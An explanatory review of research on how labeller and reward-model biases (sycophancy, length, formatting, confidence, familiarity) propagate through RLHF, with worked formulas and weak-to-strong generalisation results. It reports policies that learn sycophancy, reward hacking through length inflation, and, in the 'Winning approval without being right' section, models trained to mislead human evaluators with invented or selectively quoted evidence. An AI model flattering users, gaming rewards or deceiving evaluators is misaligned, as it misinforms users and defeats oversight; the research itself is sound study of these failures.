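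Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also one of the three LLM judges that often chose sycophantic answers in the counterfactual test, but here sycophancy overturned only 8.1% of its correct choices. The two results are compatible because a slight preference can decide nearly every tie but rarely outweigh a clear difference in quality.

The second row shows one of the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. The first row shows its successor, which learned from a larger and better-filtered collection, and formatting misled it less than half as often. The successor and the Allen Institute's model were both right about 83% of the time on the original pairs, but biases overturned half as many of the successor's correct choices. A developer who checks only how well a reward model predicts people's choices could miss this difference.

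These figures exaggerate the bias of the best reward models, because rewriting a response also changes its score at random. For the Skywork model in the first row, rewriting turned 288 correct choices into wrong ones, but it also turned 243 wrong choices into correct ones. The difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 1,087 and 118, which clearly shows a bias.

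Style has larger effects in other tests. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested three reward models on RM-Bench. The models were 87% to 93% accurate when the better answer also had the more attractive style, and 46% to 52% accurate when the worse answer did. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 97% on the standard RewardBench test but only 52% on RM-Bench when the worse answer had the more attractive style.

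*BiasReducer* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in which voters rejected the longer or more formatted answer. The benchmark is useful for testing whether a reward model relies too much on style, but it doesn't reliably show whether that bias came from the voters or the model. If most voters like formatting, a reward model that copied this preference perfectly would still do badly on pairs chosen because the voters went against it.

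### How much can be charged to labellers?

Labellers plausibly account for much of reward models' preference for formatting, since people show it just as strongly in counterfactual tests. Some of that preference is taste rather than error. Labellers probably account for little of the models' preference for padding, and the counterfactual tests give no reason to attribute the models' tolerance of jargon to them.

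*A Long Way to Go* (2023) tried to remove the length bias by balancing the training data for length. On one dataset, the reward model still favoured longer answers. On another, balancing weakened the link between length and score, and the reward model still predicted preferences better than chance. So an imbalance in the labels explains part of the bias in some cases, but it doesn't always explain all of it.

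The source of sycophancy is the hardest to identify. Labellers choose agreeable responses somewhat more often, and they sometimes fall for false arguments they can't check. But in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found that most sycophancy appears before preference training. They tested three families of open language models on three benchmarks, at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more to blame than people's preferences.

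They measured the behaviour of language models, not the scores of reward models, so their results don't show that labellers' preferences are harmless. The results do suggest another source of bias. A reward model usually starts as a language model that has already had some of this training, so it may lean towards agreement before it learns from any preference comparisons.

None of these studies can quantify the labellers' share. To do that, researchers would need to train a reward model only on the choices of a known group of labellers, then have the same people judge counterfactual pairs under the same conditions. The labellers' preference on those pairs would be the b in the earlier calculation, and anything added to b would come from the reward model. Even then, b would include the labellers' tastes as well as their errors.

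## What happens when a policy is optimised against a biased reward model?

Features that the reward model favours usually become more common in the policy's answers during training, and the increase can be much larger than the bias in the labels. If a reward model slightly prefers answers that endorse users' mistakes, a policy that sometimes endorses them can end up doing so most of the time. But biased labels don't always make a policy more sycophantic. If labellers value correct answers by more than they overrate agreeable ones, training still makes the policy less sycophantic, though less so than unbiased labels would.

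### How training changes a behaviour

Suppose a user states a false belief. Let g(y) be 1 if response y endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it, so that the average of g is the share of responses that agree with the error. Each response's probability after training is its old probability times exp(ηr(y)), divided by Z, the average of exp(ηr) under the base policy. The new average of g is therefore the base policy's average of g × exp(ηr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average gives the central result of Shapira and colleagues:

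change in average g = Cov(g, exp(ηr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance under the base policy. It is positive when g and exp(ηr) tend to rise together. The result holds for any bounded measure of behaviour, such as response length when there is a maximum. The right-hand side depends only on the base policy and the reward model, so a developer could in principle estimate the change before training.

For a behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't, the formula becomes

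change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the base policy's responses that agree with the user, m₁ is the average of exp(ηr) over those responses, and m₀ is its average over the responses that correct the user. Sycophancy rises if m₁ is larger than m₀ and falls if m₁ is smaller. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base policy almost always or almost never agrees, so a policy that almost always corrects a particular mistake changes little, at least while η is low.

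When η is small, exp(ηr) is approximately 1 + ηr, so m₁ − m₀ is approximately η times the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses. The direction of the change under weak optimisation therefore depends only on this difference.

Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring responses matter most. Suppose every answer that corrects the user scores 1, while 95% of answers that agree with the user score 0 and the other 5% score 3. Correcting answers score 0.85 points higher on average. If the base policy agrees with the user 30% of the time, training at optimisation strength η = 1 lowers that to 24%, but training at η = 2 raises it to 55%, because it makes the few agreeing answers that score 3 much more likely. A developer who tested only the weaker setting would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

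Best-of-N selection behaves in much the same way. Let U(y) be the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than y. A draft wins if the other N − 1 drafts all score lower, which happens with probability U(y)^(N−1), so

change in average g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Here only the order of the scores matters, not the size of the gap.

### A reward gap of 0.6

Suppose the reward model scores answers that agree with a user's error 0.6 points higher than answers that correct it. Labellers who followed the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 would produce this gap if they chose the agreeing answer 65% of the time. Training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by exp(0.6η), which is 1.8 at η = 1 and 20 at η = 5. The table shows how often the resulting policy agrees with the error.

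| Base policy | η = 1 | η = 5 | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 44% | 90% | 76% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 17% | 4% | 15% |

If scores vary in the same way within both groups, the figures for η stay the same. The best-of-N figures would be lower, because some correcting answers would then outscore some agreeing ones.

In the bottom row, sycophancy remains uncommon, but at η = 5 it is 17 times as common as before. If millions of people use the system, this increase could matter even though the percentage is low.

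The bias in real labels may be smaller than in this example. Sharma and colleagues' estimate for HH-RLHF implies an agreement bonus of about 0.24 points. If the answers were otherwise equal in value, this bonus would raise the 30% to 35% at η = 1 and to 59% at η = 5.

Developers often use settings that correspond to much higher values of η. In its main experiments, *A Long Way to Go* used a penalty for leaving the base policy equivalent to an η of 25, and *Reward Bias Substitution* used one equivalent to an η of 50. These values are not directly comparable with those in the table, because reward models use different scales, some training algorithms rescale the rewards, and training may stop before the policy reaches the exact solution.

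The same arithmetic makes RLHF useful, because optimisation amplifies whatever the reward model favours, whether correct answers or flattery. If labellers choose the correct answer 65% of the time and otherwise err at random, training at η = 5 raises the share of correct answers from 30% to 90%.

A policy can therefore be more one-sided than its labellers even if they made no mistakes. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the standard training objective distorts people's preferences even when the reward model captures them perfectly. Suppose 51% of people prefer answer A to answer B as a matter of taste, which gives A a reward 0.04 points higher than B's. If the base policy writes both answers equally often, training at η = 50 makes it write A 88% of the time. Lowering η to 1 reproduces the 51%, but only for a base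 policy that wrote both answers equally often.

### From labellers' choices to the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap back to the labels. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting response, they calculate the log-odds that labellers choose the agreeing one, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is now the probability of that choice. They then average these log-odds over all such pairs, weighted by how often the base policy writes each response, to get a statistic B.

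If labellers' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for each pair equal the difference between the two fitted scores. B then equals the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses, and its sign determines whether weak optimisation raises or lowers sycophancy. The proof already assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any response any score, so collecting more labels of the same kind or training a larger reward model can't change the sign.

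B measures labellers' overall preference, which combines their bias with whatever they value in a correct answer. Suppose correcting answers are really worth 1 point more than agreeing ones, and labellers add 0.4 points for agreement. B is then −0.6. From a base of 30%, training at η = 1 lowers the rate of agreement to 19%, whereas unbiased labels would have lowered it to 14%. The bias has done some harm, but a comparison of the policy before and after training would still show an improvement. If labellers added 1.6 points instead, B would be +0.6, as in the table. This may help explain why Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised sycophancy in only some of the models they tested.

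B can be negative even when most choices favour agreement, because log-odds give great weight to near-certain choices. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat the correction 60% of the time, while the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, yet B is about −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that such rare, strong losses can outweigh mild wins for any majority short of unanimity.

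A developer can take little reassurance from this caveat, though, because in the same example sycophancy falls only when η is below about 0.1. At η = 1, the rate of agreement rises from 30% to 37%, because training almost eliminates the terrible agreeing answers but makes the other agreeing answers more common.

The curve that links quality to choices may also be wrong. In that case B and the fitted reward gap can have opposite signs, and Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four responses in which B is 0.32 and the gap is −0.07. But they also prove that a large enough B is safe from this problem. If all the actual and predicted choice probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the predictions are wrong by ε on average, a positive gap is certain whenever

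B > ε / (δ(1 − δ))

If the probabilities are between 10% and 90% and the average error is 3 percentage points, B must exceed 0.33. So a strong preference for agreement would persist despite a moderately wrong assumption about random error.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why labellers might favour agreement. A labeller may choose the more supportive answer without sharing the user's belief, or she may share the user's misconception and take the correction for a mistake. The second reason should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, so they conjecture that having someone else label them would produce less sycophantic policies. They don't test this, but it is consistent with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that Chatbot Arena voters, who judge their own conversations, favoured agreement with invalid moral claims much more than HH-RLHF crowdworkers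 did.

Even if a dataset is balanced between two sides of a political debate, labellers could still favour responses that agree with the user. The reward model could then learn to reward agreement with whichever side the user takes.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests in which the user suggests a wrong answer or asks whether the chatbot is sure of its first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three fairly small public reward models (0.4 to 7 billion parameters), trained on human comparisons, then scored all 128 answers.

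The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. So these reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, but on the others they would push a policy towards the user's mistake.

The team then separated the prompts on which the reward model favoured agreement from those on which it favoured correction, and had a different language model answer them with best-of-N selection. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the first set of prompts and fell on the second, as the theory predicts. Some movement in these directions was likely because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. But the result shows that a reward gap measured on answers written under instructions to agree or correct carries over to answers that another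 model writes without such instructions. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before, although one pair of models isn't enough to identify which part of the training was responsible.

The paper acknowledges that, in the first step, the instruction to support the user may have made answers warmer and more confident as well as more agreeable. The team didn't control for length or sentiment, so some of the measured preference for agreement could be a preference for a warmer, more confident style.

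The experiment also tests only the step from reward model to policy. Nobody asked labellers to compare the same answers, so we don't know whether B was positive on the prompts where the reward models favoured agreement.

### Longer answers

Researchers noticed that policies gave longer answers as training went on years before they had a theory to explain it. *A Long Way to Go* trained language models with 7 billion parameters against three reward models. One of these had learned from WebGPT, a dataset of labellers' comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Training against it increased the average answer length from 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to 230.

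To find out how much of the rise in reward came from length, the team grouped the answers by length into bands of 20 tokens and compared the average scores before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the scores within bands barely changed, and only 2% of the improvement came from anything other than length. That share was 27% for a reward model trained on artificial comparisons and 53% for one trained on Stack Exchange votes.

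The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting WebGPT answers beat those of the starting policy in 56% of comparisons, nearly matching the 58% achieved with the reward model. Language models simulated the human judges and may have favoured longer answers themselves, but that can't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight drafts produced longer answers than the length-only policy, which averaged 118 tokens, yet those answers won only 48% of the time. The comparison reflects poorly on the WebGPT reward model, which predicted labellers' choices only 61.5% of the time.

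Weaker optimisation sometimes kept answers shorter. Tripling the penalty for moving away from the base policy, which lowers η from 25 to about 8, held WebGPT answers to 120 tokens but made almost no difference with the other two reward models.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that optimising a policy against one reward model might not raise its score on another trained on the same data. Because the reward models share the same labels, the labels can't fully explain errors that differ between them. Combining several reward models, especially ones from separate pretraining runs, reduced the policy's exploitation of these errors. It didn't end the exploitation, because all the reward models shared some error patterns. Biased labels would produce shared errors, but so would similar training methods.

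The problem persists even with better reward models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two recent Qwen3 language models on prompts from Chatbot Arena, using the 8-billion-parameter, Llama-based version of Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward model. Formatting and length misled this reward model relatively rarely in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The table shows scores on two benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers, with the average answer length in tokens in brackets.

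| Policy | Arena-Hard before | Arena-Hard after | AlpacaEval before | AlpacaEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) |

Answers at least doubled in length in all four cases, while the scores rose in three and fell in one. When Li and colleagues scaled down the reward for longer answers, the policies scored at least as well on both benchmarks, and their answers stayed close to the original length. So most of the extra text added nothing that the judges valued.

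This growth can occur even when the reward model penalises padding on test pairs, which is surprising. In Fein and colleagues' maths test, for example, padding the correct answers lowered the accuracy of a Llama-based Skywork reward model from 75% to 68%. One possible explanation is that elaboration raises scores on Chatbot Arena prompts but not on school maths questions. Another is that training produces kinds of long answer that the test pairs don't contain.

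*Reward Bias Substitution* develops the second explanation into a proof. Suppose a developer corrects one bias in a reward model and checks the result on a fixed set of responses. The paper constructs four base policies for which the reward model, the correction and every result of the check are identical. The correction succeeds cleanly with one policy, improves quality with another but shifts it towards a different superficial feature, and lowers quality with the other two. A test on fixed responses can't distinguish these cases, because the outcome depends on which responses the policy goes on to write.

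An experiment in the same paper shows this kind of shift. The team trained a small Llama model against the Skywork reward model that Li and colleagues used, with a penalty for length. The average answer fell from 204 tokens to 170, but the policy stated more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. Short answers leave less room to express doubt, and reward models already tend to give lower scores to answers that do, so the policy could easily recover some of the lost reward by stating more confidence.

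Longer answers after training are weak evidence that labellers overrated length, because length can also grow when no labeller has compared any responses. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward came from checklists of what a good answer should or shouldn't contain, and responses grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778 during training. Longer responses satisfied more of the items that required something to be present, but length had essentially no relationship with the items that required something to be absent. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a similar increase on legal and financial questions, where language models graded the responses. The average length rose from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900 with every grader, and the paper notes that this could reflect useful detail as well as exploitation of the reward.

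### Winning approval without being right

People often notice and reject padding, but a policy does more harm if it learns to write mistakes that people accept. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training can teach a policy to do this.

In the main task, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The team trained the model against two reward models in turn, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgments of answers and arguments for this kind of task. The team also trained a model to write short programs, but had too few human judgments to fit a reward model for programming. People in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests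 available.

The team then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to evaluate the outputs. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers had ten. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether the model had produced an output before or after training. The last column covers only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

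| Reward used in training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 | 31% → 46% | up 18 percentage points |

The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. They reported that the trained model invented or selectively quoted evidence and made consistent but false arguments. The model trained on programming wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the obvious bugs that people look for.

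These results bear more directly on labeller error than the results on padding do, because the policies exploited weaknesses that real people share. If those weaknesses had been unique to the reward models, training would have raised the scores without making people more likely to accept wrong answers. Because people's approval rose while accuracy didn't, a developer who checked the trained policy by asking more people for their opinion would have concluded that training had worked.

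It is less clear that mistakes in the original labels caused the problem. The task-specific reward model was trained on judgments from people who had no time limit and were asked to do their best, yet it led to the largest increase in evaluators' errors. It may have learned to reward arguments that looked good because it couldn't reliably check them against the passage. The programming reward didn't come from labels, although it correlated with the evaluators' judgments almost as strongly as those judgments correlated with one another (0.59 against 0.63).

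The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were hard for them. A policy that can't get more answers right can raise its reward only by making its answers more convincing. A stronger policy could do either, so training might also improve its accuracy. But it would face the same incentive on questions beyond its ability, which are also the hardest for people to check.

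### A deployed case

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it had made the model too flattering. Shapira and colleagues cite an account in which OpenAI attributed a change for the worse to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals during training.

The covariance result shows how this could happen without any change in people's judgments. Suppose the reward combines two signals. The main one scores correcting answers 0.5 points higher than agreeing ones, and a second, based on users' immediate reactions, scores agreeing answers 1 point higher. If the second signal has a weight of 20%, correcting answers lead by 0.2 points overall, and training at η = 5 lowers the rate of agreement from 30% to 14%. If it has a weight of 50%, agreeing answers lead by 0.25 points, and the same training raises the rate from 30% to 60%.

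A user's thumbs-up is a short-term signal, but it isn't a clean example of labeller error. A labeller asked to pick the more helpful of two answers can pick the wrong one. A user who clicks thumbs-up because she enjoyed a compliment has reported her enjoyment accurately, and any mistake lies in treating it as proof that the answer was good. She has also seen only one answer, so her click doesn't show whether she would have preferred an honest correction, and the Bradley-Terry model doesn't directly apply to it. A developer who knew exactly how labellers err would still not know how much weight to give her enjoyment.

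## Does knowledge from pretraining correct labellers' errors?

Knowledge from pretraining can correct a labeller's error when few labels repeat the same error and it contradicts something the network already represents well. It does little to correct habits such as favouring long or agreeable answers, because a network can easily represent these habits and they recur across thousands of comparisons. Pretrained networks also have their own biases, and labellers seem to share one of them, a preference for familiar text.

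### The argument from priors

A reward model starts as a pretrained network, and its pretraining text includes people checking facts, correcting one another and complaining about padded prose. The network may therefore already represent whether a statement is true and whether an answer does what the user asked. A learner's prior is what it favours before it sees any data. According to the argument from priors, the network favours concepts such as truth and helpfulness so strongly that the labels only need to indicate which concept is the right one. If labellers choose the true answer 70% of the time, "true answers are better" explains most of the labels, and the network can treat the rest as noise.

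Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, make this argument about a weak supervisor and a strong model. They reason that a model able to write complicated code should also know whether the code follows the user's instructions, so the supervisor only needs to "elicit what the strong model already knows". The paper also says that the strong model might instead learn to predict what the supervisor would say, including the supervisor's mistakes.

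A similar disagreement runs through the debate about whether advanced AI will share human values. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett considered whether leading figures at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, should now think alignment easier than they did. He raised the question because GPT-4 seemed to follow directions and respect moral limits fairly well. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that it will be easy to instil human values in an AI. One reply, *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, grants that an AI "will find it easy to predict what we wanted", but predicts that the AI's own motives will match our wishes only under conditions like those of training.

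That debate is mostly about future systems that pursue goals, whereas a reward model only produces scores. But just as such a system could represent what people want without acting on it, a reward model can represent the correct answer without giving it the highest score. A network can represent both why the popular answer to the Linda problem is wrong and that most people give it. The labels determine which of the two its scores follow. If most labellers choose the wrong answer, "what people choose" predicts their labels better than "what is true", and a network that represents people more accurately will also predict their mistakes better.

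### How quickly labels outweigh a prior

Suppose a network can explain the labels by assuming either that labellers reward only quality or that they also reward length, and the second explanation is true. As in the earlier example, a short answer is worth 1.0 and its padded version 0.6, but labellers add 1.0 to the padded version for its length, so they choose it 65% of the time. If they rewarded only quality, they would choose it 40% of the time.

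Each choice of the padded version multiplies the odds of the length explanation by 1.6, and each choice of the short one multiplies them by 0.59. On average, about 57 comparisons cancel a prior of 1,000 to 1 in favour of quality. A prior of a million to one takes only twice as many to cancel, because independent comparisons multiply the odds. If the labellers were merely careless and chose the padded version 45% of the time, further comparisons would strengthen the correct explanation.

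Training a network is not the same as updating odds, and nobody can state a network's prior as a single number. The calculation still suggests that a prior should help most early in training and help less as labels with the same bias accumulate.

### Strong models trained on weak labels

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, tested the argument with a small language model in place of the labeller. They first fine-tuned the small model (trained it further) on correct labels for some task. The small model then labelled new examples, and the team fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. Their measure of success is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

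(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (best accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the other two. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

All the models came from the GPT-4 family. On 22 standard language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students could recover over 40% when the supervisor was only slightly weaker, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. On the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, they usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

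Burns and colleagues leave open why reward modelling did so much worse. In an extra step, they trained the student to write the responses in the preference data, without showing it which ones people had preferred. This raised the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when measured against a model that had both the same extra training and correct labels. So the relevant concepts may have been present in the pretrained network but hard to elicit with weak labels. Reward modelling probably also did worse because a labeller's choice between two chatbot responses depends partly on the company's instructions and on taste, whereas the answers to science questions appear in pretraining text.

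The reward modelling result can't show whether knowledge from pretraining corrects people's errors, because the labels treated as correct in that task were people's own preferences, including any biases they shared.

The students behaved much as the calculation suggests. When the student was far larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the reward modelling data often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student trained this way should copy its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap.

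Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them, which favours the argument from priors. The team also made the student rely more on its prior by adding a term to the training objective that reinforces its confident predictions, even where the labels contradict them. On the language tasks, with the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

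Human labellers' errors may be harder for a student model to correct than a small language model's errors. Burns and colleagues warn that their students may never have learned the features needed to imitate a weak model's mistakes, whereas pretraining text is full of human mistakes. Their experiments are three years old and today's models are much stronger, but *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between students trained on weak labels and models trained on true ones.

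### Which errors a strong model copies

Two equally accurate supervisors can have very different effects on a student. Burns and colleagues showed this with simple classifiers that judged answers to science questions from a language model's internal features. The supervisors used only some of the features and the students used all of them, so a student could reproduce every mistake its supervisor made. These students did little better than their supervisors. The team then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct ones and flipped enough at random to match the supervisors' accuracy. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels.

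In another test, the team flipped the labels of the longest prompts, so the errors depended only on length. The student models learned to copy these errors much faster than those of a real weak model.

In the most extreme test, which is close to sycophancy, each question came with a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", and the stated opinion always matched the supervisor's label. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, because a student could predict every label by agreeing with the prompt. Even the method that reinforces confident predictions recovered less than 5%, compared with about 80% without the added sentence. Real preference data are far less one-sided, since labellers choose agreeable responses only somewhat more often than others. But when a labeller shares the user's misconception, the labels have the same structure, because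 a model can predict the labeller's mistake from the prompt.

Later theory explains these results by what the student can represent. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that a student corrects its supervisor when it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes without adding errors of its own. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a formula for regression, where the task is to predict a number. The student's true error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the student's remaining error on the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's error is 10 and the student's remaining error on its labels is 4, the student's true error is at most 6, whereas a student that fits the labels perfectly also has a true error of 10.

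In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study linear learners. The student filters out the supervisor's errors that it can't represent and inherits the rest in full. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two worlds. The student's error is 3 in the world where the largest errors lie outside what it can represent, and 6, worse than its supervisors, in the world where they lie inside. Li and Cai also prove that comparing several supervisors doesn't reveal an error they all share. Developers have the same difficulty with labellers who agree.

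Large networks are not linear learners, so we can't use the theory to predict how much of a given bias they will copy. It does suggest that pretrained knowledge will struggle to correct the common biases, which favour length, formatting, confidence or agreement with the user, because a network can easily represent these features. Random slips should be easier to correct, because they follow no pattern that a network could learn instead of the pretrained concept of a good answer.

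More labels don't always help, even when the student represents the task better than its supervisor. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, illustrate this with pictures of cows, usually in pastures, and camels, usually in deserts. A weak model trained on such pictures may rely partly on the background. In a simplified regression setting, they prove that with enough weak labels the student always beats the weak model if unusual backgrounds are equally common in the pictures the weak model was trained on and the pictures it labels. If the proportions differ, the student may fail to improve however many labels it gets. Something similar could happen with a labeller who learned from reading forums that long answers tend to be thorough, and now judges chatbot answers padded by training.

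### When labellers and the base model favour the same text

So far, the prior has at least pulled against the labellers' errors. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that on one feature it pulls in the same direction. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Labellers should therefore favour conventional wording, which is also what a pretrained language model finds most probable. The paper writes the reward as

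r(y) = true reward(y) + α log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability that the base model gives to response y, and α measures how strongly labellers favour familiar text. (The full equation has a noise term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when labellers compare two responses.)

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α using HelpSteer, a public dataset in which labellers rated each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. The paper takes 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and checks whether the response to which a base model assigned the higher probability also had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α is 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

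Matching on correctness rules out greater accuracy as the reason familiar text was rated higher, but it doesn't rule out other merits. A clumsy or rambling response is improbable under the base model and also deserves a lower rating, so part of α may measure writing quality rather than labellers' error.

The effect on a policy follows from the formula for the trained policy, policy(y) ∝ base policy(y) × exp(η r(y)). If the base policy is the model that defines p(y), the familiarity term contributes exp(ηα log p(y)), which equals p(y) raised to the power ηα. The result is

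policy(y) ∝ base policy(y)^(1 + ηα) × exp(η × true reward(y))

With a positive α, the exponent is greater than 1, so responses that were already common become more common. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse. Suppose four jokes about coffee are equally good, and the base policy produces one of them 40% of the time and the others 20% each. With no bias, training does not change these shares at any value of η. With α = 0.2, the most common joke's share rises to 57% at η = 5 and to 84% at η = 15.

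We can't tell from the estimates of α how strong the narrowing is in practice, because they are based on log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response. If the per-token measure is an average, an α of 0.57 becomes 0.0057 for a whole 100-token response. At η = 50, the exponent is then about 1.3, not the 29.5 we would get by using 0.57 directly. For a ten-token joke it is about 3.9, so the effect could be large for very short answers and slight for essays.

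Other evidence is also mixed. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two independent answers from the same model match. Before the researchers fine-tuned them, three of four models gave matching answers to survey questions 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as human respondents did. On programming problems, where the researchers measured how similar two solutions were, some models' solutions varied more than people's. A shared preference for familiar text can't fully explain these results if they depend so much on the task.

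Later training also seems to hide much of the variety a model learned in pretraining without destroying it. When Zhang and colleagues asked chatbots for several responses along with the probability of each, their creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with an ordinary request.

### Biases that come from the base model

A reward model can inherit a bias from the pretrained model it is built on, even when labellers have no particular bias. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work by some of the same researchers, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based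 one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

Across 27 positively worded prompts, Llama-based models systematically ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. Across 27 negatively worded prompts, such as those asking for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The team found the same split in the probabilities that the Gemma and Llama language models gave to these words, including in versions that had only been pretrained. When the team compared language models of different sizes from the two families, the gap between "Love" and "Freedom" generally widened as the models grew, so larger models don't seem to be converging on a single ranking of what matters to people.

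Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap, but the same number did not close the gap between Qwen and either Llama or Gemma. Two reward models from other researchers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method deliberately preserved parts of the base model and may have preserved its leanings too.

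Neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a mistake, and one-word answers differ greatly from the responses that users read. We don't know how often these leanings would reverse the ranking of two ordinary answers. But the experiments show that a prior contains more than knowledge of facts and human intentions. When the comparisons don't settle which answer is better, the choice of base model helps determine which one the reward model prefers, and a developer may never notice. Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that most sycophancy appears before preference training, which suggests that more harmful leanings can enter in the same way.

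### When a prior helps

Knowledge from pretraining is more likely to correct an error when few labels reinforce that error, however large the dataset is. The labeller who accepted that Georgia produces the most peaches in the United States contradicted pretraining text, which contains the right answer. Hardly any other comparisons concern peaches, so little in the data would teach a reward model her mistake, and it may well score the correct answer higher the next time the question comes up. Her weakness for confident writing, however, can affect her choices about peaches, tax law and poetry alike. Each of those choices is further evidence for rewarding confidence, and thousands of them will outweigh a prior strong enough to withstand one wrong label about peaches.

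A prior also helps little on questions whose answers are missing or wrong in the pretraining text. Labellers are most likely to need correcting on obscure or disputed topics, where the network's knowledge is likely to be weakest.

The base policy also offers some protection, because if it rarely writes bad answers, the reward model has few to reward. Strong optimisation can still overcome this protection. For example, training at η = 5 raised agreement with a user's error from 1% to 17%.

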